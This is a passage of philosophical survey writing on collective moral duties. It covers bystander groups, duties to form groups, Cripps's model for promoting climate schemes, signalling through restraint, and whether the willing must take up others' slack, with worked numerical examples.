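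Kahn's ranking of the two precautions also depends on the kind of harm. She lists climate change as an example of an essentially aggregative harm, but cutting one's own emissions works to a small extent whatever others do. She allows that people probably must avoid contributing to a serious harm when doing so is easy, each contribution makes the harm worse and they have no reason to contribute. For many luxury emissions, then, her principle requires both restraint and efforts to create a scheme.

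### What an unorganised group leaves to its members

A crowd can also face a harm that it did nothing to cause. In 1970 Virginia Held asked whether "a random collection of individuals" could be morally responsible for failing to act. In the case that Schwenkenbecher (2014) quotes in *Joint Moral Duties*, one person is beating another to death while bystanders watch. Two or more of the bystanders could very probably subdue the attacker without serious injury. Held thinks we would hold the bystanders responsible for failing to act as a group.

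One of Held's conditions for blame is that the action needed must be obvious to a reasonable person. CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) applies this requirement to passengers who did nothing while a man attacked a woman on their train. But people who do not yet know what to do may still be to blame. As Petersson (2007) explains in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, Held's view allows that people may collectively fail by not forming a group or adopting a way of deciding. This amounts to a promotional duty, which falls on people because they are able to help.

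In a later essay, Held wrote that the responsibility of such a gathering is distributed among its members. Radenovic (2024) calls this wording careless, because the responsibility of people who calmly watch someone drown is not divided among them. This objection seems right, since the presence of forty-nine other onlookers does not reduce each person's blame to one-fiftieth of what a lone onlooker would bear.

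Petersson's more serious worry is that causal involvement alone would spread blame too widely. Suppose two people could have lifted a girder off an injured man, but nobody did. Everyone who was not there lifting it is causally involved in his death, since any two of them would have saved him by lifting it. Blaming only the right people requires something more that links them to the failure, such as a shared conception of themselves as a unit that could have acted. Petersson also reports Stanley Bates's observation that the groups in Held's examples all have at least an informal way of deciding things. The people in a train carriage can see one another and talk, but several billion emitters cannot, so Held's examples offer only limited support for a duty that falls on all of them.

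In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins avoids the problem of blaming a crowd by arguing that the crowd has no duty.

1. Only agents can have duties to act, and a crowd with no way of making decisions is not an agent.
2. Nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do, and no individual can perform an action that requires an organised group.
3. So until the crowd organises, nobody has a duty to perform the group's action.
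4. But individuals can take steps towards forming an organised group, and in suitable conditions they have a duty to do so. Once the group exists, it acquires the duty to act.

Schwenkenbecher objects that if the duties are only individual, bystanders who all walk away have failed to do their own small parts, but nobody has failed to save the victim. People also don't always need an organised group to carry out a rescue. In 2011 eight passers-by lifted a burning car off a motorcyclist without one, after several attempts with too few people. She thinks people in such cases hold a duty jointly. Each must first find out whether there is a joint duty, and do her part if there is. If there isn't, because they cannot yet act together, each must try to make joint action possible or help in some other way, whichever is more promising.

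On either view, someone standing beside the car should do almost the same thing. The views differ more about what people may be blamed for afterwards. In *On individual and shared obligations*, Björnsson offers a way to blame people for the outcome without treating the crowd as an agent. On his account, several people share an obligation to do something if doing it is morally important and would result, in a normal way, if they all cared as much as morality can demand. Suppose some teenagers have chased a cat up a tree, and it takes two people to put up a ladder. If one is willing and the rest refuse, she has no individual obligation to get the cat down, because she can't do it alone. But the teenagers may still share an obligation to get it down, since they would do so if they all cared enough.

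Valentini's tourists are in the same position as the teenagers who refuse. They would have moved the boulder if they had all cared enough about the couple, so they shared an obligation and broke it, even if none had an individual duty to push. This answers Valentini's worry that no one would be to blame, but it offers less guidance to a lone tourist who does care. Björnsson thinks the reasons behind a shared obligation also give individuals a reason to help as best they can, at least when success is likely enough. If success is too unlikely, the shared obligation remains but does not require her to do anything.

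### When a group has already done harm

A different problem arises when a group has caused harm but none of its members has done enough wrong to owe a remedy. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* (Collins 2017) begins with the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand jet into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which killed 257 people. The official inquiry blamed the airline's administrative procedures more than the people whose mistake led to the crash. Somebody ought to help the victims' families, and Collins asks how that duty could pass to individuals.

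She rejects two common answers. The first looks for individual wrongs, which will often fail because employees may have acted reasonably on the information they had. The second holds people who intend to take part in a joint activity accountable for what the others do. But two strangers on opposite sides of the world might each intend to start a socialist revolution with whoever else intends it, and if one of them hurts someone, the other did not do it.

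Collins's own answer rests on commitments. Suppose people commit to one another to pursue a permissible end, and their reasonable pursuit of it leads to harm. If no individual's wrongdoing can explain a duty to repair that harm, each of them must bear some of the burden of repairing it. For example, Bert and Charles commit to putting on free concerts in the town square. Bert takes reasonable care but drops his piano on a passer-by's foot, and he cannot pay the hospital bill. Collins thinks Charles must help to pay, and that he owes this partly to Bert. In her view, people who exchange commitments can expect support from one another, which she compares to a form of insurance.

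Commitments can be implicit, but they limit who must contribute. An airline's safety engineer has probably committed herself to its passengers' safety, while a cabin cleaner may not have. On climate change, Collins suggests that many employers and employees have committed themselves to keeping a company profitable, and must help repair the harm its pollution does. She admits that this leaves part of the gap unfilled.

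The account works well for the concert, but in the pollution case it oddly implies that a worker devoted to her firm's success owes the victims more than a self-employed man who emits just as much. The victims' claim seems to depend on the emissions, not on her commitment to the firm. Commitments are more useful for explaining what the members of a partly formed scheme owe one another. For example, states that have signed a climate pledge have given each other grounds to complain if one leaves the rest to deal with the consequences.

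### Who must act, and at what cost?

| Foundation | Whom it binds | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes's laws of nature | Anyone whose own safety depends on an agreement | Sincere effort always, compliance only when others are reliable |
| Kant's civil condition | People who cannot avoid living side by side | Very strict between individuals, who may force one another to join |
| Rawls's natural duty | Everyone | Stops when the cost is too high |
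| Beneficence, as Valentini describes it | Anyone able to help | Moderate, and the victims cannot demand it |
| Kahn's precautions | Contributors to the harm | In proportion to the harm and the chance of success, and stricter than for bystanders |
| Held's random collections | People on the scene who could act together | Strict when the action is obvious and fairly safe |
| Collins's duty to form a group | Individuals who can help to form one | Requires steps towards a group, not success |
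| Collins's commitments | People who have committed themselves to one another | Can require payment without any fault |

Several of these foundations can apply to the same person. Imagine that a woman on Cripps's crowded bridge and a man watching from the bank both see it begin to sway. Both can help, so both have some duty to get the crowd moving. The woman also has a duty to avoid contributing to the collapse. If organising the exit meant missing a train, the man might be able to argue that this was too much to ask, but the woman would have a much weaker excuse.

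This does not mean that she should do more of the organising. If the man has a loudhailer and nobody can hear her over the crowd, he should do most of the shouting, because his efforts are far more likely to work. Having contributed to a harm affects how much a person must be willing to sacrifice, while her ability to help affects what the sacrifice would achieve. A large emitter with great influence over other emitters has both kinds of reason to promote a scheme. Under Kahn's principle, a small emitter whom nobody listens to may have more reason to cut her own emissions than to run a campaign that is almost certain to fail.

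## What does a duty to promote a scheme ask of an agent?

Someone who accepts a promotional duty still has to decide how to fulfil it. She could vote, march, write to politicians, join the vegan movement or invest in renewable energy, but she doesn't have time to do all of these well. In *Individual Climate Justice Duties*, Cripps proposes the Cooperative Promotional Model as a way of choosing.

### The Cooperative Promotional Model

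As Cripps first states the duty, each person should act with motivated others to promote global progress on limiting climate change and adapting to it, as far as she can without an unreasonable burden on herself. This progress should be fair, efficient and effective. The duty applies to what Cripps calls the global elite, meaning most people in rich countries and the rich minority in poorer ones.

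"Acting together" is a broad term. Suppose several climbers come across tourists stranded on a hillside. The climbers act together if they are the local mountain rescue team following its usual procedure, or strangers who talk it over and divide the work. They also act together if each goes to the nearest tourist without a word, because that is the obvious way to share the job.

Cripps calls the members of the elite who want to fulfil the duty the Motivated, and the rest the Unmotivated. The Motivated cannot act as one body, because they live all over the world and have no way of making decisions together. But many smaller groups exist among them, from informal circles to large charities, and others could easily form. A willing person has to decide which group to join or start, and in the model, she does this in four steps.

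1. Work out how the willing could best divide their efforts among the groups, given each group's chance of success and how well their projects fit together.
2. Work out where she fits in, given her skills, her influence, what each role would cost her and what each group needs, compared with other willing people.
3. Allow for the mistakes that other willing people are likely to make.
4. Change course when the facts change, or when she learns more about them.

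Cripps illustrates the steps with a rescue. Fifty people are stranded on an island without adequate boats, and a dangerous storm is due the next day. Twenty people on the mainland all want to help. They could use one big boat, which is the most likely to succeed, or several small boats, which are riskier but would be the only option in certain unlikely weather.

Cripps gives no further numbers, but suppose it takes twelve people to prepare the big boat and eight to prepare the small ones. At the first step, a rescuer sees that twenty people are just enough for both, so they should split up to keep both options open. (If there were only fifteen, they should all work on the big boat.) At the second step, an engineer among them expects to be most useful mending the big boat. At the third, she notices that fifteen others have gone to the big boat and only four to the small ones. She should join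 the four, and try to bring three of the fifteen with her. At the fourth step, if the weather settles long enough to use the big boat, everyone at the small boats should go and help with it.

The third step distinguishes the model from Regan's co-operative utilitarianism, under which agents should also find the best plan for the willing. Regan excludes from the group anyone who has misread the situation. Cripps expects well-meaning people to make regular misjudgements, for instance by favouring projects close to home, and she treats them as partners whose errors the others should make up for. Agents should often do the same thing under both theories, since Regan's agents also adapt to people outside their group.

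### Restraint as a means of promotion

On this model, cutting one's own emissions is one more way of promoting collective action. Cripps thinks such cuts can encourage others to do the same and show governments that voters would accept regulation. If enough people coordinate their cuts, they also reduce emissions directly. In her summary for the University of Edinburgh, she adds that campaigners may have to make cuts to avoid seeming hypocritical, a point Johnson also makes.

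In *Unethical Consumption & Obligations to Signal*, Lawford-Smith develops the idea of restraint as a signal. Her main concern is goods made in sweatshops or with conflict minerals. People often fail to organise against such practices because each believes that nobody else is willing. Lawford-Smith argues that each person ought at least to avoid giving others reason to believe this. A person can signal a conditional commitment, which is a promise to accept a burden if specified others accept it too.

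A signal that takes no effort or money may not convince anyone. In one of Lawford-Smith's examples, you admire a woman wearing a T-shirt with the message that she will offset her emissions if you will, then find activists around the corner handing out the T-shirts for free. Publicly refusing to buy unethical goods is more convincing because it takes some trouble. The more trouble a signal takes, the more it conveys, so choosing a vegan café indicates very little in a city full of them. Lawford-Smith accepts signals that take little effort, such as sharing a campaign video, when they support an existing organisation, but the effort matters when people are trying to form a new group.

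Cripps points out that a change must involve real sacrifice to show that someone would accept higher fuel prices, but people are more likely to copy changes that look easy or enjoyable. She cites a study of attempts to persuade people to eat insects, in which taste and trendiness were more persuasive than health or environmental benefits. Since such sacrifices may be too much to ask of some people, she thinks the duty will more often require easy changes that others can copy. These changes can also influence companies, as when growing numbers of vegans led shops to stock more plant-based food, which made it easier for others to change their diets.

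The tension is less serious than it looks, because the two kinds of change can be aimed at different people. A shopkeeper who stocks oat milk doesn't care whether customers are sincere, but households deciding whether to pay for a shared heating system care very much about one another's sincerity, and might reasonably ask each household for a deposit.

It is less certain that signals spread far. Lawford-Smith describes their growth as exponential because each person who responds influences others, but that happens only if each signaller brings in more than one new signaller on average. If the average is 0.2, the first signaller adds 0.2 of a person, then 0.04, then 0.008, and the total never exceeds a quarter of a person. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, doubts that a government will notice one person taking the subway. She thinks a friend who sees eco-friendly products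 in someone's house might well switch to them, but that most people have a tiny chance of starting a change large enough to affect the climate.

### Campaign, cut back or both?

Cripps answers the objection that one person's promotion makes no difference by appealing to small chances of large effects and, in case that fails, to Nefsky's account of helping. The first appeal is more secure, and it lets us compare promotion directly with restraint.

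In the additive version of the ten-actor example, one actor's safety measure adds 4 to the group's total. Suppose the actor could instead spend 2 on campaigning for a scheme under which all ten take the measure, which would be worth 40. If the campaign raises the chance of the scheme by *p*, its expected net total is 40*p* − 2. This is more than 4 only if *p* exceeds 15 per cent. (When campaigning cost 6, as in the earlier comparison, *p* had to exceed 25 per cent.)

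The table adds the option of doing both. The scheme then contributes 36 instead of 40, because one of the ten measures is already in place.

| Increase in the chance of a scheme | Measure only | Campaign only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 15% | 4 | 4 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 4 | 10 | 12.8 |

An actor that can do both should never campaign without also taking the measure, since the measure always increases the total. The 15 per cent test therefore applies only to actors that have to choose. In the threshold version, where a lone measure achieves nothing, campaigning is worthwhile if *p* exceeds 5 per cent.

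Placani objects that promotional acts can be inefficient too, and in the additive version her objection holds whenever *p* is below 15 per cent. This threshold falls as the group grows, so campaigning may still be worthwhile for ordinary people, even though nobody has that much influence over a country. If each measure still costs 6 and produces 10 in total, a scheme for a million actors is worth 4 million, and a campaign costing 2 is better than lone restraint if it raises the chance of the scheme by more than 1.5 in a million. For *N* actors the threshold is 1.5/*N*. Promotion is therefore the better choice in large groups only if a campaigner's influence shrinks more slowly than the group grows. An organiser who is good at recruiting others may meet that condition, but someone who only signs a petition may not.

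### When the scheme will come too late

The comparison also leaves out time. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, ranks the duty to create a scheme first in the long run, but adds a duty of restraint when serious harm is imminent and a scheme would take too long. The duty of restraint applies only while the outcome is undecided and enough restraint could help prevent the harm. It ends once a fair and effective scheme is in place, though people must then follow the scheme's rules and check that it keeps working.

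To consider who must show restraint in the meantime, Kahn imagines a lake into which twenty people release chemical A, thirty release chemical B and forty release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any amounts of all three together produce a gas that kills six people. A principle drawn from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work would require restraint only from the twenty, the smallest group that could prevent the deaths. Kahn would require it from all ninety. She thinks singling out the twenty is unfair, and also unsafe because the deaths would occur if even one of them disobeyed.

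Her rule is only slightly safer in this case. Suppose each person has a 90 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. If only the twenty have the duty, there is a 12 per cent chance that they all comply. If all ninety have it, there is a 17 per cent chance that, for at least one of the chemicals, everyone who releases it complies. Restraint will probably fail under either rule, and the six people would be much safer if someone could get chemical A banned and guard the stocks. In cases like this, even an imminent threat may be a reason to put most of one's effort into organising.

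### How much can the duty cost?

The limit of "reasonable cost" could be very high, because climate change is a harm that people cause, and people may have to give up a great deal to avoid harming others. Cripps notes that philosophers dispute whether this applies to individuals, who control so little of what the whole group does. She provisionally suggests that nobody has to accept even a temporary serious interference with a central human interest. So the duty would not require anyone to break a leg, or to leave her young children for even a few weeks.

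She does not lower the limit on the grounds that many people share the duty. Following Anja Karnein, she holds that other people's inaction can change what a person must do but not how much that person can be required to sacrifice. She also wonders whether the limit is too low, since societies have expected far greater sacrifices in wartime. The model works with any limit, because even someone with only a few hours a month to give has to decide how to use them.

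Lawford-Smith thinks a boycott often demands too much to be a duty when its only purpose is to avoid contributing to harm, yet she defends the same boycott as a duty to signal. She reconciles these claims by arguing that how much a duty can reasonably demand depends on the good at stake. One unsold T-shirt does little for the workers in a sweatshop, but a large organised group of consumers might change how the factory operates. Her argument works only if the signal has a fair chance of helping to create such a group, so it doesn't cover a boycott that nobody else notices.

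### Three challenges and an amendment

Cripps raises three challenges to her own model, the first of which is that it requires too much knowledge. An agent has to estimate the prospects of many groups, how their work fits together and what other people will do. Finding all this out could use up everything she can reasonably give, so that she never acts. Cripps replies that any duty to compare long-term consequences has this problem, and that people can share the work. Some could set up organisations to compare approaches, as effective altruists do for charities. Others could rely on existing groups to investigate, and then choose the one that best suits their skills.

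This reply makes the duty manageable, but anyone who relies on a group to judge its own usefulness will probably get too favourable an assessment. Kahn also makes investigation the first step. She points out that, depending on which institutions already exist and how well they work, the right strategy may be to join a political party, put pressure on a government or found a new organisation.

The second challenge is that motivated people disagree. They may have different ideas of a fair scheme, or care about other things as well. Britain's Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, for instance, supports climate action but opposes most tidal barrages and lagoons, and some wind farms, because they harm wildlife. Such groups may block one another's projects, or keep pushing an unpopular option, hoping that everyone else will give in.

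The Unmotivated are the third challenge. Cripps doesn't want the willing to carry the whole burden forever, because that would be unfair and probably ineffective. So the willing have to win over some of the Unmotivated, or find other ways to make them bear a fair share. They are unlikely to succeed completely, and persuading reluctant people may mean giving up things that some of the willing care about, such as a landscape.

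Because of the second and third challenges, Cripps concludes that full fairness, efficiency and effectiveness may not be compatible. She amends the duty so that motivated people should do what best promotes effective progress, as fairly and efficiently as is feasible. If a fair treaty would fail to prevent severe harm and a less fair one would succeed, they should work for the less fair one. This seems right, since the people threatened by the harm have more at stake than those who share the burden. But governments that would gain from an unfair treaty have a strong incentive to call a fair one infeasible, so campaigners should try to find out whether it is before they give up on fairness.

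Cripps leaves open what a motivated person must do if tidal lagoons are the most efficient option but would harm birds she loves. This person might have to promote the lagoons anyway, or she might be free to campaign against them until everyone has agreed on a scheme. Cripps prefers a middle course, in which the bird lover may not obstruct the lagoons but may work on something else, such as aid for adaptation.

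This does not quite fit the amended duty, which requires her to do whatever *best* promotes progress. One way to reconcile them is to treat campaigning for something one thinks wrong as a personal burden. The bird lover could then decline because the burden is unreasonable, just as a seasick rescuer could decline to crew a boat. The bird lover would still have to spend her effort elsewhere.

### Token advocacy

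An open-ended duty is easy to fulfil in name only. Someone might sign one petition a year and think she has done enough. Johnson's version makes it hard to say why she is wrong, because it leaves the amount of effort open. Cripps allows less freedom, because she asks people to do what would help most until the burden on them reaches the limit. Signing one petition a year is far less of a burden than a broken leg, so it fails this standard. But almost everyone fails it, so it does little to distinguish a token effort from a decent one.

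Nefsky suggests a more moderate standard. She compares Ms. Lavish, who takes her gas-guzzling SUV for a drive most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. A single drive by either may do the same expected harm, so a theory that forbids each of Lavish's drives must also forbid Green's, which Nefsky finds implausible. She concludes that the duty is to keep one's emissions low *enough* over time, and that Lavish violates it by driving like this regularly. She extends the point to petitions and protests, so that a person may skip a march because she would rather go to the cinema, but may not skip every march for ten years and do nothing else instead.

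This still leaves open how much is enough, which we can't determine by counting acts. A celebrity's short message to millions of followers may achieve more than another person's year of meetings, but the celebrity has not necessarily done enough. On Cripps's model, influence affects how much a person can achieve for a given sacrifice, and the message required almost none. A man who looks after a severely disabled partner might do much less and still have done all that anyone could ask.

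Motives matter as well. *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties* argues that fulfilling an open-ended duty consists in forming enough of certain attitudes to count as having the end that the duty requires. On that view, someone who signs a petition only to stop thinking about the problem has not fulfilled her duty, even if the petition succeeds. This explains what is wrong with token advocacy, but a sincere wish for a scheme is not enough if she never acts on it. It is also hard for other people to check whether her wish is sincere.

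Others can check whether an agent is promoting a scheme by looking at how she responds to events. Kahn describes the duty as one of acting responsively, adjusting one's steps to the situation and to what others do. A person who wants a scheme will find out whether her petition achieved anything, and try something else if it didn't. She will also turn up when a group that could succeed asks for help she is able to give. By the same test, a company's public support for a carbon tax is only token if the company goes on paying a trade association to defeat a bill before parliament that would introduce the tax.

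## How much must the willing do when others do nothing?

Someone who signs one petition a year does too little, but people who take the duty seriously may face too much, because the less others do, the more work is left for them. In *Taking up the slack?* (2013), the political theorist David Miller considers cases in which many agents could avert a harm together and each knows what a fair share of the work would be, but some refuse to do theirs. He asks whether the others must then take up the slack by doing more than their own fair share. One of Miller's examples is an agreement to protect ocean fish, under which stocks will hold steady if every country keeps to its quota.

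A fair scheme sets each agent's part on the assumption that everyone else will do theirs, so anyone who defends a mimicking duty needs to explain how much an agent owes when others do nothing. In the earlier example, the fair scheme would limit Anna to 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If most people keep emitting 10, the total will be far too high, and she needs to know whether cutting to 2 tonnes is enough or whether she should also pay to reduce emissions elsewhere.

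Campaigns have the same problem. Suppose a campaign for a carbon tax needs forty people to give one evening a month, and only ten turn up. Either each of the ten gives four evenings a month or only a quarter of the work gets done. Cripps's limit on how much a person must sacrifice for promotion does not settle whether the ten must do the extra work, because four evenings a month may be well within that limit and still be four times a fair share.

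### Where the shortfall can fall

In *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, Caney (2016) describes a just scheme as one that requires only as much work as it takes to give the victims all the protection they are entitled to, and that divides this work fairly. He points out that if some agents don't do their part, either the victims get less protection or somebody else bears more than they should. He lists six possible responses.

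- *Target modification.* Agents aim for less. For example, governments might accept more warming than the "well below 2°C" of the Paris Agreement.
- *Responsibility reallocation.* The willing do the shirkers' part as well as their own, as when one teacher marks the exam scripts that a colleague has left.
- *Burden-shifting I.* The willing use methods that harm third parties and that they would otherwise have to avoid, such as a hydroelectric dam that displaces indigenous people.
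- *Burden-shifting II.* The victims impose costs on the shirkers in ways that would normally be wrong. Brandstedt (2017), reviewing this work in *Non-Ideal Climate Justice*, suggests that a farmer in a poor country might take possession of low-carbon technology as an act of civil disobedience.
- *Compromising other moral ideals.* Agents give up something valuable that nobody has a claim to, for instance by flooding a place of great natural value to generate power.
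- *Changing the incentive structure.* Agents make future shirking less likely, by creating new institutions, subsidising clean technology or campaigning against fossil fuel subsidies, on which governments spent $548 billion in 2013.

The last response is a form of promotion. The debate about fair shares is mostly about the first two. If the willing need not do more, the victims bear the shortfall unless one of the other responses removes it.

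Caney argues that the right response varies from agent to agent, because agents differ in what they have and in what they can change. He thinks a wealthy American might have to cut her emissions further when others fail to cut theirs, but finds it implausible to ask the same of a Bangladeshi villager. A respected member of a community hostile to climate policy can change more minds there than an outsider can.

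### Murphy's limit and Miller's

Liam Murphy argues in his 2000 book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* that nobody has to sacrifice more for others than she would have to if everyone complied. He rejects the principle that each person must do as much good as possible, because under it those who still give must give more whenever someone else stops. Murphy thinks the real fault of utilitarianism is that it makes unfair demands on those who comply, not that it demands too much, as many critics say. He proposes a "compliance condition", which *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes. Under this condition, a principle of beneficence may not demand more of an agent as she expects less compliance from others.

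The duty can still be demanding under this limit. If ending severe poverty would require a tenth of every rich person's income, each would owe a tenth even if nobody else gave.

Murphy sets this limit because he regards beneficence as a collective project. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain, he thinks each individual has her own duty not to harm people, but that the duty to help them belongs jointly to everyone in a position to help. Each member of this group owes a fair share of the help, and that share does not grow when others neglect theirs.

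Murphy's limit therefore applies more clearly to Cripps's holidaymakers, who could save a drowning child, than to the crowd on her bridge, who are endangering the children below. If Placani and Kahn are right that emitters have a duty because they contribute to harm, an emitter cannot excuse herself just by citing that limit.

The limit is hardest to accept when helping is easy. In Horton's *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011), Jane and John come across two drowning children, and each could save one with little sacrifice. John refuses. Jane saves one child and could easily save the other, but that would be more than her fair share. Horton reads Murphy as accepting that Jane may leave the second child to drown. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, Murphy thinks his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though it would apply to repeated ones.

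Miller defends a similar limit for a different reason. If a fallen tree had kept John from the water, nobody would be responsible for the second child's danger, and Jane would have to deal with it. But John is a moral agent who could have helped and who answers for his refusal. On Miller's view, he remains responsible for the child he abandoned, and that responsibility does not pass to Jane just because he ignored it.

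Miller's conclusion concerns only justice, so it is milder than it sounds. He accepts that Jane has a humanitarian obligation to save the second child, but denies that others may force her to do so. Valentini similarly says that the poor can demand a fair share from each citizen but should be grateful for anything more. Miller and his critics can therefore agree that Jane should go back into the water. They disagree about whether justice requires it, which matters a great deal when the agents are states and someone proposes to enforce the duty.

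### What the victims are owed

Miller is right that John remains responsible, but it does not follow that Jane has no duty of justice. People often have to deal with the results of other people's wrongs. Stemplowska (2019) points out in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* that no decent person thinks bystanders may owe help to children orphaned by disease but not to children orphaned by murder. The murderer is wholly responsible for the second group's loss, but those children need help just as much as the first group.

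Anja Karnein concludes more generally that what an agent owes to a third party is separate from how she stands towards the other people who share the duty. Jane can hold John's unfairness against him, but the child in the water has done nothing unfair to her, and her grievance against John is no reason to let the child drown. On Karnein's view, the unfairness counts towards any compensation the shirkers may owe to the people who took up their slack, but it does not reduce what those people owe to the victims.

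Stemplowska also argues against the idea that shares stay fixed. Murphy's limit requires choosing a moment to divide the task and keeping the shares the same afterwards, but if ten adults reach a pond one after another, it is hard to say which moment that should be. She also borrows an example from Victor Tadros, in which ten adults stand beside a pond where ten children are drowning, and one adult saves all ten with no noticeable burden to herself. If shares never changed, the other nine adults would still have a duty to save a child each, even though no children were left in the water. If their duties have instead lapsed because there is nothing left to do, as seems obvious, then each person's duty depends on what others have done.

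Murphy can consistently let demands fall when someone else does the work, because his condition only prevents them from rising. But he can then no longer defend the condition by saying that each person's share is fixed. He needs another reason why duties may shrink when others do more but not grow when others do less.

Stemplowska argues that someone who could end another person's dire need may refuse only if the burden of helping would be unreasonable. If saving a second child would be a reasonable burden when a tree has blocked John's path, it is also reasonable when John has walked off, because the burden is no heavier. She concludes that agents should put solving the problem before fairness, and should choose the fairest solution that works.

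She does not extend this to every shared task. She doubts that lecturers must mark a lazy colleague's exams, or that parents who stay to tidy up after a school event must do the work of those who left. This restriction is sensible, but it means her argument does not show that agents must always take up the slack. The argument applies to climate change to the extent that the extra effort would spare people hunger, disease or the loss of their homes. Sabine Hohl and Dominic Roser make a related case for states in *Stepping in for the Polluters?* (2011), citing the human rights violations associated with climate change as a reason to make up for other states' failures.

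### Is it unfair to ask for more?

Murphy's critics usually accept that Jane's position is unfair, but Murphy himself hesitates to say so. He argues that a demand to take up the slack is not unfair in the standard sense, because it would apply equally to anyone in Jane's position.

Horton replies that people can treat everyone alike and still treat them all unfairly. He imagines a prisoner, Jake, who agrees to do a month of extra work in return for extra rations. At the end of the month, the warden says that Jake must work another to get them. The warden can't defend this by saying that he treats every prisoner the same way, because he has broken an agreement with each of them. Demands to take up the slack break a different rule of fairness, which is that everyone who *should* contribute to a common task should share its burdens, not only those who do contribute.

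This gives Murphy a better objection to such demands, but it supports a weaker limit. Unfairness comes in degrees, and other considerations can outweigh it. When Jane can save a life with little sacrifice, the unfairness to her is slight and she should save the second child. The objection gets stronger as the extra sacrifice grows, and Horton thinks it may become decisive even when the benefit to others is great.

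Horton therefore disagrees with Karnein and Stemplowska about rescues that require a serious sacrifice. Suppose saving the second child would leave Jane with a broken arm, and she would have to accept this if a landslide had kept John away. On Horton's view, she might be excused from the rescue because John refused to help. It is hard to see how she could justify refusing to the child, who is in the same danger either way. Stemplowska has the better view of such cases. Horton's weighing is more plausible for lesser needs, such as a new village hall, where villagers who have already given generously may reasonably resent having to pay their neighbours' shares too.

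### Who treats the willing unfairly?

In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) agrees that the willing must take up at least some of the slack and that this is unfair to them. But he thinks the unfairness comes from the people who shirk, not, as Murphy and Miller hold, from the principle that requires others to step in. If John stays on the bank and Jane saves both children, John has wronged both the child he should have saved and Jane, by leaving his work to her. Finley calls this a double wrong, and it answers the complaint that a duty to take up the slack excuses shirkers.

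His account is most useful when several people shirk. Suppose six children are drowning and three swimmers are nearby, each of whom could easily save two children and could manage three at most. Smith and Jones do nothing, so the remaining swimmer saves a third child. Jones then offers an excuse. Since Smith was never going to help, the two active swimmers would have had to save three children each, so Jones has not added to anyone's work. Smith can say the same about Jones. (The excuse is only about burdens, of course. Three children are dead whom Jones could have saved.)

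Finley rejects the excuse by comparing it with a case of poisoning. Smith and Jones each have one of the antidote's two ingredients, which work only together. If Smith refuses to hand his over while Jones hurries to help, only Smith is to blame for the death. If neither is willing, both are to blame, although neither could have saved the victim alone. Jones is to blame in that case because she was unwilling and her unwillingness, together with Smith's, was enough to cause the death.

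The same excuse is available in the threshold version of the ten-actor example. If only five actors take the safety measure, each of the other five can say that a sixth would still have left the group short of eight. By Finley's reasoning, this excuses an actor only if that actor was ready to act and the others were not.

L. Jonathan Cohen raised a more practical objection. If everyone knows that conscientious people will make up any deficiency, anyone tempted to shirk can expect the work to get done anyway. Finley answers that shirking would still be wrong, but admits that the temptation remains. That is a reason to combine slack-taking with efforts to deter shirking. Italy did something similar. By Finley's count, its navy rescued some 200,000 people in the Mediterranean, and Italy then appealed to the rest of the European Union to share the cost.

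In *Ideal Theory and Its Fairness Role*, Moen (2022) suggests how a legal system might distinguish shirkers from people who merely decline to do more than their share. In an example he takes from Elizabeth Ashford, two boats each carry enough life jackets for a whole group of struggling swimmers. One boat leaves without helping anyone, and the other saves half the swimmers and then stops. Even if the law required the second crew to save everyone, Moen thinks it could punish the first crew more harshly for also leaving others with an unfair burden.

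Someone who acquires a duty in this way may be genuinely bound by it and also have a moral complaint about having it. Moreau defends this possibility in *Objectionable Obligations*. One of her examples is rescue workers who live near badly laid railway tracks. They must keep pulling people out of wrecks, but they can object that negligent companies and officials have put them in this position. Moreau thinks such a complaint can justify a claim to compensation, and may also give everyone else a duty to help change the circumstances, in this case by getting the tracks repaired.

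### Five willing actors

The arguments so far mostly concern cases where each extra effort saves someone. A fair-share limit has a different effect when success depends on a minimum total. In the threshold version of the ten-actor example, an actor loses 6 for each measure it takes, and every actor gains 10 if the group takes at least eight measures. Suppose five actors are willing and the other five will do nothing. If each willing actor takes one measure, each loses 6 and nobody is protected.

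Suppose actors can divide measures and take more than one, perhaps by paying into a common fund. If five willing actors split the eight measures equally, each takes on 1.6. Each pays 9.6 and gains 10, leaving it 0.4 better off than if nobody had acted. The five idle actors gain 10 each. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of willing actors.

| Willing actors | Measures each | Cost to each | Net gain to each |
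|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | −2 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 16 | −6 |

If no actor has to pay more than 6, the group needs at least eight willing actors to reach eight measures. If the limit is an equal share of the necessary cost, which is 4.8, the group falls short with even one shirker, because the other nine take 0.8 of a measure each and produce only 7.2.

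A limit of this kind can excuse the willing altogether. Moen agrees with Valentini that nobody has to do a fair share that is bound to be useless, and cites Jeremy Waldron's view that a duty to comply with institutions depends on their being effective. If five actors need not do more than a fair share, and a fair share is useless, they need not do anything. Yet by doing more, the five could protect all ten and come out slightly ahead themselves, so doing their part is pointless only if they have already ruled out doing more.

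The example does not refute Murphy, because his limit concerns sacrifices for other people and these five would also be helping themselves. If the measures protected only outsiders, each of the five would contribute 9.6 and get nothing back, and Murphy could still say that this was too much to require. But he would have to accept that the outsiders lose all their protection because half the actors shirked, and that five people who each did exactly what fairness required had wasted 30 between them. In a threshold case, an agent who wants to help therefore has to ask what total is needed and who will contribute to it, as well as what her fair share is.

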